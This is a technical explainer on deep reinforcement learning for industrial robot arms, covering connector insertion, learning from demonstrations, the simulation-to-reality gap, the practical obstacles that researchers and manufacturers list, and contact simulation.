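# Deep reinforcement learning in industrial robotics: the simulation gap, sample cost, safety and reliability

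## How factory robots are programmed and how reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by attempting it many times and adjusting its behaviour according to a numerical score. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network. On a robot, the result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands for the arm. Researchers have trained policies that plug in connectors, fit pegs into holes and push keys into locks. Very little of this work has reached factories. *BANSAI* (Alt, Dvorak and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers there still program robots overwhelmingly by traditional means.

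Most industrial robots are jointed arms that carry a gripper, a welding torch or some other tool. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted a record five million of them at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China.

### An ordinary robot station

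A typical station consists of the arm, its controller, a conveyor or feeder that brings the parts, and fixtures, which are clamps and shaped holders that keep every part in the same place. The programmer uses a handheld control called a teach pendant to move the arm to each position in the task and store it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, limits the arm's speed to 250 mm per second during this work because the programmer may be standing within its reach. In production, the arm replays the stored motions at full speed. It needs very little sensing because the fixtures hold the parts in the same place, and the correct motion stays the same as long as the parts and surroundings do.

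Many manufacturers buy the station from an integrator, a firm that designs, programs and commissions robot stations; others use their own engineers. Alt and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot-software firm ArtiMinds, describe the usual process, which begins when a programmer writes a first version of the program. Engineers then commission the station, usually away from the factory, by running the program on the physical station and adjusting it until it meets the requirements for quality, robustness and cycle time (the time taken to complete one unit of work). At handover, the customer carries out acceptance tests and the station undergoes safety certification. During ramp-up, the factory raises the line speed in steps while engineers retune the program for conditions that the integrator's workshop did not reproduce, such as another supplier's parts, different lighting or vibration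 from neighbouring machines. The station may then run for years, with further tuning after wear, repairs and product changes.

Engineers continue to adjust numbers in a certified robot station's program, such as speeds and forces, but they seldom change the program's structure, because the station may already have been certified in that form. Replacing part of the program with a neural network is a structural change. The integrator must also analyse the hazards of each application. The rules for this work are in ISO 10218-2, a recently revised international standard that covers a robot cell from design and commissioning through to disposal (ISO, 2025).

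This labour adds substantially to the price of even a basic installation. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates that a simple arm station costs about $60,000, including $20,000 for set-up and personnel but excluding vision systems, custom tooling and cell integration. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Europe and found that the robot itself was a small fraction of the price of automating a line. Interviewees also said that small changes to a line can mean calling the integrator back. Those interviews are six years old, and collaborative robots, lighter arms meant to work near people, were supposed to make integrators unnecessary. Stieler (2026), in the trade publication *The Robot Report*, calls that promise a myth, though he is a consultant who studies integrators.

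### Inserting a connector by rule

Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket. The arm returns to a taught position very precisely, but the plug may sit slightly askew in the gripper and the socket may be a little out of place. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) cites tolerances of up to 2 mm either way for automotive connectors. An arm that only followed its stored path would drive the plug into the housing.

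Programmers handle this with a force sensor and a search. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) hired two commercial vendors to solve a set of connector insertions as a baseline for learned policies, and described the routine. The arm moves to a taught pose (a position and orientation) just short of contact, then advances until the sensor registers a force above a threshold. It slides the plug outwards in a spiral while pressing it against the board with a constant light force. A sudden movement deeper than a set distance indicates that the plug has found the socket, and the program stops the search.

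Success depends mainly on the thresholds. In a published version for general assembly parts, *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing*, Watson, Miller and Correll (2020) set the contact threshold at 1 newton, the largest spiral radius at 4 mm and the search speed at 2 mm per second. When their program detects a sideways twist on the wrist of more than 0.9 newton-metres, a sign that the part has dropped in and the walls of the hole now grip it, it pushes the part all the way in.

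Geometry limits how fast a spiral can be. A round peg drops in only when its centre comes within the clearance of the hole's centre, where clearance means the space between the part and the hole, here measured on each side. If the clearance is $c$, neighbouring turns of the spiral can lie at most $2c$ apart, or the peg may pass over the hole between them. Covering a search circle of radius $R$ with turns a distance $p$ apart takes a path of length

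$$L \approx \frac{\pi R^2}{p}.$$

With a clearance of 0.1 mm and a search radius of 2 mm, the search path is about 63 mm long, which takes half a minute at Watson and colleagues' speed. Doubling the uncertainty in position, and with it the search radius, quadruples the time. Bevelled edges on real parts widen the target and shorten the search, but this rapid growth in search time explains why integrators put so much effort into fixtures. The vendors' routines handled offsets of about 2 mm, and Kernbach and colleagues give the same range for rule-based systems generally.

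Engineers have to choose the pressure, spacing, speed and depth threshold for each connector, and they usually start from experience and refine by trial. Luo and colleagues report that their vendors spent a fair amount of time engineering a solution and then tuned it again for every connector type. A product change can therefore mean new fixtures, newly taught positions, another round of tuning and perhaps another visit from the integrator. A car maker can spread the cost of these changes over hundreds of thousands of identical units, but a firm that makes a few hundred of each model cannot. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a 2026 survey of the research literature, lists the cost of reprogramming for frequent product changes among the main reasons to look for something more adaptable.

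### The same insertion as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies what counts as success and what the robot can sense and do, and the robot learns by trial and error how to move. The mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The insertion task of Luo and colleagues illustrates each of these elements.

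The state, $s$, is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the plug and socket are, how fast the arm is moving, and how the surfaces touch. The robot receives only an observation, a partial and noisy view of the state. In the simplest version, Luo and colleagues supplied the position and velocity of the tool; other versions added wrist forces or a camera image. In their key-and-lock task, the policy received no information about how far to one side of the lock the key had started, so it had to learn to find the keyhole by feel.

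At each time step the policy picks an action, $a$, which here is a velocity for the tool. The physical world then produces a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a reward, $r$, which is one if the plug finishes within a tolerance of its target and zero otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or timeout. Luo and colleagues allowed ten seconds per attempt and ended it early if the tool left its permitted workspace.

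A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; in practice the network works from the observation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and twenty decisions a second, an insertion that succeeds after two seconds has a return of about 0.68 from the start, and one that takes eight seconds has a return of about 0.20. The discount therefore favours quick insertions even though the reward does not depend on speed.

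Since the reward arrives only at the end, the robot needs some way to tell which of its earlier movements helped. A value function supplies this. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when the robot follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The second function obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right],$$

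where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. The equation says that the value of a move equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Credit therefore travels backwards. The robot first learns that pushing is worth a lot when the plug is nearly home, then that lining the plug up over the socket is worth something because pushing comes next, and so on back to the start of the attempt.

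Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The critic estimates $Q$. After each recorded step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference. The actor is the policy, and the algorithm shifts it towards actions with higher estimated $Q$. Most current work on robot arms uses some form of this scheme.

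To improve, the robot must also try movements whose outcome it does not know, which researchers call exploration. Usually the algorithm adds random variation to the actions. If the robot is rewarded only for success, this can fail completely, because random movements almost never seat a connector and the critic cannot learn when every reward is zero. Luo and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without any human examples on their connectors, and no version solved the task. Engineers can instead write a reward that rises as the plug gets closer, but that takes work for each task and needs measurements that the robot may not have.

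### On-policy and off-policy data

Algorithms differ in which attempts they can learn from. An on-policy method, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular choice in simulation, uses only attempts made by the current policy. Once the policy changes, the algorithm discards the old attempts because they no longer show how the current policy behaves. An off-policy method can learn from steps that any controller produced, including an earlier version of the policy or a person. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) gives Q-learning as the classic example. This works because the Bellman equation depends only on what followed when the robot took action $a$ in state $s$, not on why the robot took it.

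Off-policy methods keep their data in a replay buffer, a store of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ from which the algorithm samples repeatedly. This reuse is a great advantage on a physical robot, where every attempt takes real time. Luo and colleagues never deleted anything from the buffer. They first filled it with human demonstrations, and during training a person occasionally took over, for instance when the plug had slipped down outside the socket wall and the policy could not recover. About ten such corrections were enough for success. The drawback of reusing stored data is that the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the data may hardly cover, and its estimates there can be badly wrong.

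### Impedance control

Learned policies for contact tasks seldom drive the motors directly. They usually sit on top of impedance control, a low-level controller that makes the arm yield like a spring. The controller pulls the tool towards a target position $x_d$ with a force

$$F = K(x_d - x) + D(\dot{x}_d - \dot{x}),$$

where $x$ is the tool's actual position, $K$ the stiffness and $D$ the damping. If the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and the target lies 10 mm beyond a surface that blocks the plug, the plug presses with 5 newtons and stays there. A rigid position controller would keep increasing its effort until something gave way. The policy can therefore move the target about fairly freely, and as long as the target stays close to the tool, the contact force stays small. In *Bridging Semantics and Physical Execution* (2026) the policy can shift the tool sideways by at most 1 mm per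 decision. A close relative, admittance control, measures the contact force and turns it into a change of motion; *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026) builds its insertion policies on that.

### Learning from demonstrations

The main alternative to trial and error is to copy a person. In behavioural cloning, an operator performs the task through a remote control, and a network learns to predict the operator's action from the sensor readings at that moment. For $N$ recorded pairs of observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, training minimizes

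$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2,$$

with $f_\theta$ the network and $\theta$ its adjustable weights. This is ordinary supervised learning. It needs no reward and no exploration, and the robot makes no clumsy early attempts. Kernbach and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer manufacturing institute in Stuttgart, collected up to 300 demonstrations in which an operator steered the plug with a six-axis mouse, and trained networks on camera images and wrist forces. The resulting policies inserted five kinds of connector with an overall success rate above 90 per cent, from starting positions spread over 20 mm and 10 degrees. That spread is about ten times what rule-based searches usually handle, and the same group's earlier rule-based search had succeeded in 76.7 per cent of its attempts.

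The characteristic weakness of cloning is that errors compound. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any the operator demonstrated, which makes its next prediction a bit worse, and this continues until the robot reaches a state it cannot recover from. Cloning also provides no signal for making the policy faster or more reliable than the operator. Alt and colleagues point out that people cannot demonstrate many industrial tasks because the work demands more strength or precision than a person has. Cloning does combine well with reinforcement learning, which can start from a cloned policy that succeeds some of the time and improve it by trial and error.

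Vision-language-action models use imitation at a much larger scale. These are large pretrained policies that map camera images and a text instruction ("put the plug in the left socket") to robot actions. Developers train them on demonstrations of many tasks, often from many robots, in the hope that a new task will need only a little extra data. RT-1, an early system in this line, learned from 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 tasks. Precise contact is harder for these models than moving objects. Kernbach and colleagues cite one test in which a model completed 80 per cent of electrical plug insertions but only 25 per cent of USB insertions, though they do not give the number of attempts. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve such a model on a particular job.

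### Training in simulation or on the robot

Reinforcement learning can run its attempts in a physics simulator or on the real arm. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the task in parallel, often faster than real time, and a crushed connector does not have to be replaced. The simulator also tracks where every object is, so scoring an attempt and starting the next one are trivial. Under these conditions even an on-policy method, which needs many attempts, is practical. *Bridging Semantics and Physical Execution* uses simulation training for part of the task. A conventional spiral search finds the hole, and a PPO policy trained in simulation then finishes the insertion, with no further training on the real robot. *InsertAnything* (2026) also transfers insertion policies from simulation to physical parts. The obstacle is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real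 environment, because insertion depends on friction and contact, which are hard to simulate accurately.

Training on the real arm avoids simulation error, but it is slow. If each attempt takes ten seconds, the robot can make at most 360 an hour, and fewer when it also has to pull the plug out and return to its start. Luo and colleagues trained for twelve hours on one demanding task, plugging an HDMI cable into a moving socket. A person or an automated system must also judge each attempt and reset the scene. Because the policy moves badly early in training, Luo and colleagues allowed it only small velocities at first and widened the range as it became more reliable. Alt and colleagues consider such exploratory runs a main reason why reinforcement learning suits factories poorly. Engineers can also train in simulation first and finish on the real arm, which cuts the hours of practice but requires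 both a usable simulator and a way to score and reset attempts on the physical station.

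## The obstacles researchers and manufacturers list

Roboticists catalogued most of these difficulties before deep learning reached their field. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, described four "curses", extending the phrase "curse of dimensionality", which the mathematician Richard Bellman coined in 1957. Bellman's curse is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe a state. A seven-jointed arm that bats a ball up and down on a racket already needs 20 quantities: the position and velocity of each joint, and those of the ball in three dimensions. Dividing each quantity into ten levels would give $10^{20}$ states, far more than any robot could visit.

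The curse of real-world samples covers nearly everything that makes training on physical robots difficult. Robots wear out and need repair, and a physical task cannot run faster than real time. When a robot that is learning to balance a pole drops it, someone usually has to put the pole back. The robot's behaviour drifts with temperature and wear, so learning may never converge. Sensors and motors also respond late, which breaks the Markov assumption.

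A simulator could replace some of this practice, but Kober and colleagues identified a third curse, under-modelling. Small errors in the model accumulate until the simulated robot and the real one behave differently. Policies transferred well when the task stabilized itself and poorly when small deviations grew, as they do in pole balancing. Contact and friction were especially hard to model, and the errors did not always make a task look easier than it was. Simulations of the ball-and-racket task suggested that the bounces would be very hard to control, but they caused less trouble on the real arm.

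The last curse is goal specification. Engineers often have to add intermediate rewards to the reward for success, and the algorithm may exploit them. For example, if an engineer rewards the racket robot for keeping the ball close to a target height, the robot may simply lift the racket with the ball resting on top.

### Later lists from Google and DeepMind

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, drew up a list of nine for any real system, from robots to recommendation software. A learning system may have to

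- learn from fixed logs of an existing controller;
- learn on the real system from few samples;
- handle many continuous inputs and outputs;
- respect safety constraints;
- cope with hidden or changing conditions;
- work from vague or conflicting goals;
- explain itself to operators;
- compute actions in real time;
- tolerate delays.

The list has no separate entry for the reality gap because it starts from the premise that "there is rarely a good simulator". One of its examples is assembly, where a single arm may handle so many different objects that modelling each would be impractical. The premise is less true now for some insertion tasks, since policies trained in simulation work on physical parts. The 2019 paper also notes that the owner of a production system usually sets a minimum performance that a new policy must reach before it may run there, an obstacle that simulation does not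 remove.

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) draw on their experience at Google and its sister company X, mostly with grasping arms and walking robots. They discuss twelve challenges and call the reality gap "a major obstacle". Dimensionality no longer has its own heading, because neural networks can learn directly from camera images, but it still increases the amount of data needed, since the networks must learn to interpret those images.

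Two of the obstacles they add come from running robots for months. The first is unstable training, in which the same algorithm can give very different results depending on its settings and the random numbers that start the run. The second is persistence, the need for a robot to keep practising without damaging itself or throwing the parts it handles out of reach. Small physical changes also caused problems. The ceiling lights in their laboratory switched off for part of the night, which spoiled the camera images, and wear on one robot's gripper fingers cut the best policy's grasping success by 5 per cent within 800 grasps.

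Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, merged existing lists of challenges into one list of 18 and reviewed the proposed remedies. They found that researchers mostly tested these remedies in simulation, seldom tested them against several challenges at once, and paid little attention to running a system after launch. They excluded reliability from their review because they considered it a concern beyond the difficulties of learning.

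### Testing the nine challenges

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured how much the listed problems hurt performance. They built eight of the nine into four simulated control tasks and left out explainability, which is hard to measure objectively. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure, a four-legged one and a humanoid walk. The researchers trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each task and repeated every run with five random seeds. A perfect score on a task is about 1,000.

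Some of the problems did little harm by themselves. Adding meaningless inputs slowed learning slightly but left the final score intact on every task except the humanoid. Scores generally didn't fall much until rewards arrived dozens of time steps late, but much shorter delays in observations or actions did harm. A fully trained policy often failed completely when the experimenters changed the body it controlled, for instance by altering a limb's length or the friction.

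They then combined mild versions of the problems, each of which had left scores close to the best when applied alone. In the "easy" combination, observations and actions arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Random noise affected sensing and movement, and sensors occasionally froze or dropped out for one step. Ten irrelevant inputs were added, and the body's dimensions or joint damping varied a little between episodes. D4PG's score fell from 860 to 482 on the cart and pole, from 983 to 514 on the two-legged walker, from 999 to 788 on the quadruped and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. DMPO did worse on every task, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to about 1. In a "medium" combination, with twice the delays and three times the noise, D4PG scored 268 on the quadruped and 175 or less on the others.

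These losses do not directly predict losses in factories, since none of the tasks involves an arm or precise contact. The quadruped, the most stable of the four bodies, lost least, which fits the earlier observation by Kober and colleagues about self-stabilizing tasks. An arm under impedance control does not fall over when a command arrives late, so its losses may be closer to the quadruped's than to the humanoid's. The two algorithms also had no special defence against the problems. For delay, Ibarz and colleagues recommend giving the policy a short history of its recent observations and actions, which is easy to do. However, the combined test left out safety constraints and conflicting goals, so in that respect it was easier than a real station.

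The experiment on fixed logs is more relevant to factories, which often have records from the program already running. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recorded episodes from partly trained policies and trained algorithms on those records alone. D4PG failed on all four tasks even without added disturbance. Critic-regularized regression, a method designed for logs, performed decently on the two-legged walker and the quadruped but failed on the other two tasks. When the logs came from the "easy" combination, the method learned something useful only on the quadruped.

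### What manufacturers told interviewers

Manufacturers, by contrast, first ask whether a station will pay for itself and keep running. Sanneman and colleagues interviewed four robot makers, two applied research institutes and three large manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. The sample is small and not random, and the interviewers advise against judging a point's importance by how many companies raised it.

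Companies often cited integration as an obstacle. One large robot maker estimated that it costs four to five times as much as the robot itself. Several companies described long ramp-up periods, and some could not find enough integrators. An electronics manufacturer had moved the work in-house and made several mistakes at first, but still considered the slow start worthwhile. A car maker said that when it dismantles a production line, throwing the robots away is often cheaper than adapting them to another line. Easy-to-program robots had not yet solved this problem for the car maker because they were not robust enough for its needs.

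The car maker expected an installed robot to run about 24 hours a day, seven days a week, for at least seven years, or roughly 61,000 hours. A manufacturer of power tools and appliances said that "every minute that a robot is not moving is money out the window". The same firm had installed a vision system that broke down after small changes to the parts. A supplier's modification or a slight change in lighting could stop such a system. The firm thought deep learning needed too much data and was too unreliable for the factory floor.

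The table compares these concerns with the three research lists. "In part" means the source covers the obstacle under another heading or in a narrower form.

| Obstacle | Kober and colleagues | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) | Ibarz and colleagues | Companies interviewed by Sanneman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice data from the real system | listed | listed | listed | in part |
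| Simulator differs from reality | listed | in part | listed | in part |
| Rewards hard to specify | listed | listed | listed | – |
| Many inputs and outputs | listed | listed | in part | – |
| Delays | in part | listed | listed | – |
| Unsafe behaviour | in part | listed | listed | in part |
| Hidden or changing conditions | in part | listed | in part | listed |
| Unstable training, much tuning | – | – | listed | – |
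| Supervision and resets | in part | – | listed | – |
| Operators need explanations | – | listed | – | in part |
| Integration time and cost | – | – | – | listed |
| Years of running without stoppages | – | – | in part | listed |

The blanks in the last column need careful interpretation, because the interviewers asked about new robot technology in general and few of the companies would have had reason to think about reward functions. The blanks in the research columns are more informative, because all three groups were writing about real systems. Their lists concentrate on getting a policy to learn, and none includes the price of installing the resulting system, the availability of people to install it or the cost of changing it two years later.

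The researchers' and manufacturers' lists overlap most on changing conditions, though the timescales differ greatly. Ibarz and colleagues report that a walking robot's policy can, in extreme cases, stop working within a few weeks because the hardware has changed. An arm bolted to a factory floor probably drifts more slowly, but the car maker's requirement was seven years. An algorithm that learned from very little practice would not by itself help meet that requirement. It could cut integration costs, but only if training a policy took less skilled labour than tuning a conventional program.

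### Is the design space the real bottleneck?

Luo and colleagues argue that the size of the design space, rather than the limits of the algorithms, has kept deep reinforcement learning out of factories. The design space is the set of choices an engineer makes before and during training: which sensors to use, what an action is, how to score attempts, how to use demonstrations, and dozens of numerical settings.

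1. Researchers have invested heavily in learned assembly and made significant progress, yet industry has not adopted the results.
2. An existing algorithm is good enough. Luo and colleagues took one published in 2017, DDPGfD, which learns from demonstrations and its own attempts, and outperformed two commercial vendors on standard connectors, succeeding in 99.8 per cent of 13,096 trials.
3. The changes that made this possible were individually minor.
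4. Finding the right combination nevertheless took several years of experiments. Earlier studies offered little guidance, because they differed widely in task, connector, sensors and type of action.
5. A factory cannot afford such a search. (The paper leaves this step implicit.)
6. The size of the design space therefore explains the lack of adoption better than any weakness of the algorithms.

One of the "minor" changes Luo and colleagues made was to remove the random noise that such algorithms normally add to actions, because jitter makes it harder to enter a narrow opening and the demonstrations already supplied enough exploration. They also sampled all stored data equally, because they found that a popular scheme for favouring informative data consistently hurt performance. Another change was to express every position relative to the arm's starting point. Varying the starting point then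 has the same effect on the policy as moving the socket, so the robot can practise on many socket positions without extra machinery.

From this experience they derive three criteria for industrial use. The method must be *efficient*, meaning off-policy and able to use prior knowledge such as demonstrations, so that one algorithm adapts quickly to new tasks. It must be *economical*, solving problems that existing techniques cannot while staying simple to deploy. It must also be *evaluated* on industrial benchmarks, by reliability and cycle time, against the best commercial solutions rather than weak versions of them. They do not include safety as a criterion because they expect compliant control to provide it during the last stage of an insertion.

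The economic criterion has the least support of the three in their own study. They describe the vendors' engineering effort but do not give the cost of that effort or of their own. The third criterion addresses a real weakness in the research, and it addresses the manufacturers' doubts more directly than the other two.

Someone who blames the algorithms could accept every measurement in the paper but reject its conclusion, arguing that the design space is a burden because the algorithms are fragile. If an algorithm worked across a wide range of settings, nobody would need years to find the good ones. Ibarz and colleagues describe this fragility in detail and note that off-policy methods, the kind Luo and colleagues require, can suffer more from it than on-policy ones. Ibarz and colleagues consider algorithms that tolerate poor settings the most desirable remedy and the hardest to achieve,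 because the causes of the sensitivity have so far been hard to find. The failures without demonstrations also suggest that the algorithm cannot explore by itself, so the demonstrations and human corrections can be seen as outside help.

The difficulty of searching a large design space can similarly be blamed on simulators, since the search is slow only when each trial is slow. The moving-socket task took 12 hours, so comparing 20 settings one after another would occupy a robot for ten days. Ibarz and colleagues adjust rewards and sweep through settings in simulation before they touch the hardware. A simulator that modelled contact accurately would not reduce the number of choices, but it would make most of them quick to test.

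These positions can be judged partly by how far a good recipe carries over to other tasks. Luo and colleagues changed only the target position across the three standard connectors, which supports their claim. Harder tasks needed more changes. For the moving socket, they raised the difficulty in stages and gave the policy different inputs. For the key and lock, they gradually widened the range of starting positions. The robot failed to learn the widest range without this step, and even with it, the key went in on 87 of 100 attempts at that range. The evidence therefore favours their explanation within a family of similar parts. Outside that family, each new difficulty required new design choices, and it is hard to say whether this was because the recipe was unfinished or the algorithm was weak.

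### How the obstacles interact

Reducing one obstacle often makes another worse. Simulation, for example, reduces the need for practice on real robots, so engineers can test many more designs, but it introduces the reality gap. Engineers may also be tempted to train with information that the real robot will not have, such as the exact position of every object. Varying the simulator's physics during training makes a policy more tolerant of differences between the simulator and the real robot, but Ibarz and colleagues warn that too much variety can lower its performance.

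Training on the real robot avoids the simulation gap because the friction and delays are real, but it brings back all the problems that simulation removed. Easing one of these problems can also worsen another. Running robots around the clock yields more data under more varied lighting, but it wears the hardware, so the robots no longer behave as they did when the early data was collected. Tight safety limits protect the parts but confine the robot to a narrow set of movements, which slows learning. Adding a history of past actions is a simple way to handle delay, but it enlarges the input that the policy has to learn from.

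Combining simulated and physical training can improve on simulation alone and reduce the real-world practice a robot needs. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping policy that learned entirely in simulation and picked up objects in 70 per cent of real attempts. After 5,000 practice grasps on physical robots it reached 91 per cent, which had previously taken more than 500,000 grasps. However, picking loose objects out of a bin tolerates much larger errors than pushing a plug into a socket.

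## What the gap between simulation and reality consists of

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's results in simulation and on the real robot.

### Defining the two gaps

The reality gap has one part for motion and another for sensing. Suppose the real robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The simulator gives one probability distribution over next states, $P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)$, and the physical world gives another, $P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)$. A divergence $D$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they agree. The dynamics gap is its average over the states and actions that occur on the real robot:

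$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[\, D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

The perception gap is the corresponding average for sensor readings, where $O(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of readings in state $s$:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\left[\, D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

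The performance gap belongs to a particular policy $\pi$. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of an episode, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|.$$

Researchers often report the difference in success rate instead. The absolute value hides which environment gave the better result.

Nobody has a formula for $P_{\text{real}}$, so engineers estimate the dynamics gap indirectly. One method is to record the real robot's commands and states, feed the same commands to the simulator, and average the squared distance between the two paths over the $T$ recorded steps:

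$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2 .$$

*REALM* (2025), a benchmark for manipulation policies, reduces the error in replayed motions by fitting 14 parameters for friction and motor inertia in the simulated arm's joints. Replay runs without feedback, so small errors build up that a policy might have corrected by observing the tool's position.

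This ability to correct is one reason a large reality gap can leave only a small performance gap. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports on policies trained in a rigid-body simulator to control a flexible, tendon-driven arm. Their success rate was slightly higher in 20 trials on the real arm than in 100 simulated episodes. Twenty trials are too few to show that the policies work better on the real arm, but they would have revealed a severe drop in performance.

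A small simulation error can cause complete failure when success depends on a narrow threshold. Suppose a plug enters its socket only if it arrives within 0.05 mm of the centre, and the policy drives straight to the taught position without searching. If the real arm bends 0.06 mm more than the simulated one, every real attempt fails even though the simulated motion is almost exactly right throughout.

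A policy can perform worse or better on a real robot than in simulation. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both outcomes with the same simulator, training method and robot, a UR7e collaborative arm. A policy for fitting a drawer into a dresser succeeded in 84 per cent of simulated attempts and 15 per cent of real ones, while a peg-insertion policy succeeded in 55 per cent of simulated attempts and 85 per cent of real ones. The real-world percentages are consistent with 8 successes in 52 attempts for the drawer and 35 in 41 for the peg. The peg went in on the first grasp in only 22 per cent of real attempts, so most of the successes came after the robot dropped it, picked it up and tried again.

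### Where the differences come from

Aljalbout and colleagues call contact a key contributor to the dynamics gap. When a robot presses a rubber seal into a housing, the seal deforms, sticks and then slips, and its friction changes with sliding speed. Many simulators reduce this to one friction coefficient acting at a few points. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which transfers force-based grasping to a robot hand, physics engines also simplify part shapes and neglect the softness of the robot's own materials to run faster.

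Most simulators also treat the robot as perfectly rigid. A real arm bends a little when it presses in a bearing at full reach, which tilts the bearing. Its gears also have backlash, a small amount of free play between the teeth. A spiral search reverses the tool's direction along each axis twice per turn, and the tool may pause at each reversal while the motor takes up the play, whereas the simulated tool moves smoothly.

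A simulator with correct equations still needs correct parameter values. If an integrator replaces a gripper with one that is 300 g heavier and nobody updates the simulator, the simulated arm will stop sooner than the real one. Friction is harder to look up than mass because it depends on both contacting surfaces, dirt and lubricant.

A simulator advances time in discrete steps. With steps of 1/60 second, a peg moving at 20 mm per second advances 0.33 mm per step, about three times the difference in diameter between a standard 4 mm peg and its hole. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computation. The numerical rule that turns accelerations into new positions adds its own errors, which can accumulate over a long job such as driving a screw.

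Delay affects the force of contact. Suppose an arm lowers a plug at 50 mm per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react after first touch. In that time the target position moves 5 mm into the surface. Under impedance control with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the plug presses with 2.5 newtons, or 25 newtons at ten times the stiffness. A policy trained without the delay would not learn to slow down to compensate. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) therefore measures the time from image capture to joint command on the real arm and trains with a range of delays that covers it. Some of the lag is harder to model because it comes from filters and rate limits in the manufacturer's firmware, which customers usually cannot inspect. Factory cells also have safety functions, such as virtual walls, that the simulator may lack.

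Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. A simulated camera image of a shiny connector pin lacks the glare of a ceiling lamp, and a simulated depth image lacks the holes that real sensors leave at the edges of a housing. Simulated noise is often random jitter with a fixed distribution, while real noise varies with distance, temperature and surface. A real wrist force sensor also registers the pull of the gripper's cable, which the simulator may not model. Touch signals are so hard to match that researchers often reduce them to "contact" or "no contact". *Beyond Binary* (2026) notes that this coarse signal can transfer reliably but discards information that fine control needs.

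Which sensor or physics error matters most depends on the task. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models on five tasks and found that more realistic images raised real success rates more than more realistic physics did. The unrealistic physics in this comparison used extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness, so even crude physics errors hurt these policies less than poor images did. That ranking may not hold for inserting a connector, because the camera often loses sight of the pins just before contact.

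Some differences develop after installation. Handling thousands of plugs wears the gripper's rubber pads smooth, which weakens their grip, and a gearbox turns more stiffly on a cold morning than at midday. A simulator calibrated only at commissioning does not account for either change.

### How a simulator computes contact

Many robot simulators share a scheme that Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, set out in detail. At every time step, of length $\Delta t$, the program

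1. computes the velocity that each part would have at the end of the step if nothing touched it;
2. finds pairs of surfaces that touch or nearly touch, and records for each pair the nearest points, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces and the signed distance $d$, which is negative if the parts overlap;
3. calculates the contact forces that stop the parts from passing through each other and resist sliding;
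4. corrects the velocities with these forces and moves every part by its new velocity times $\Delta t$.

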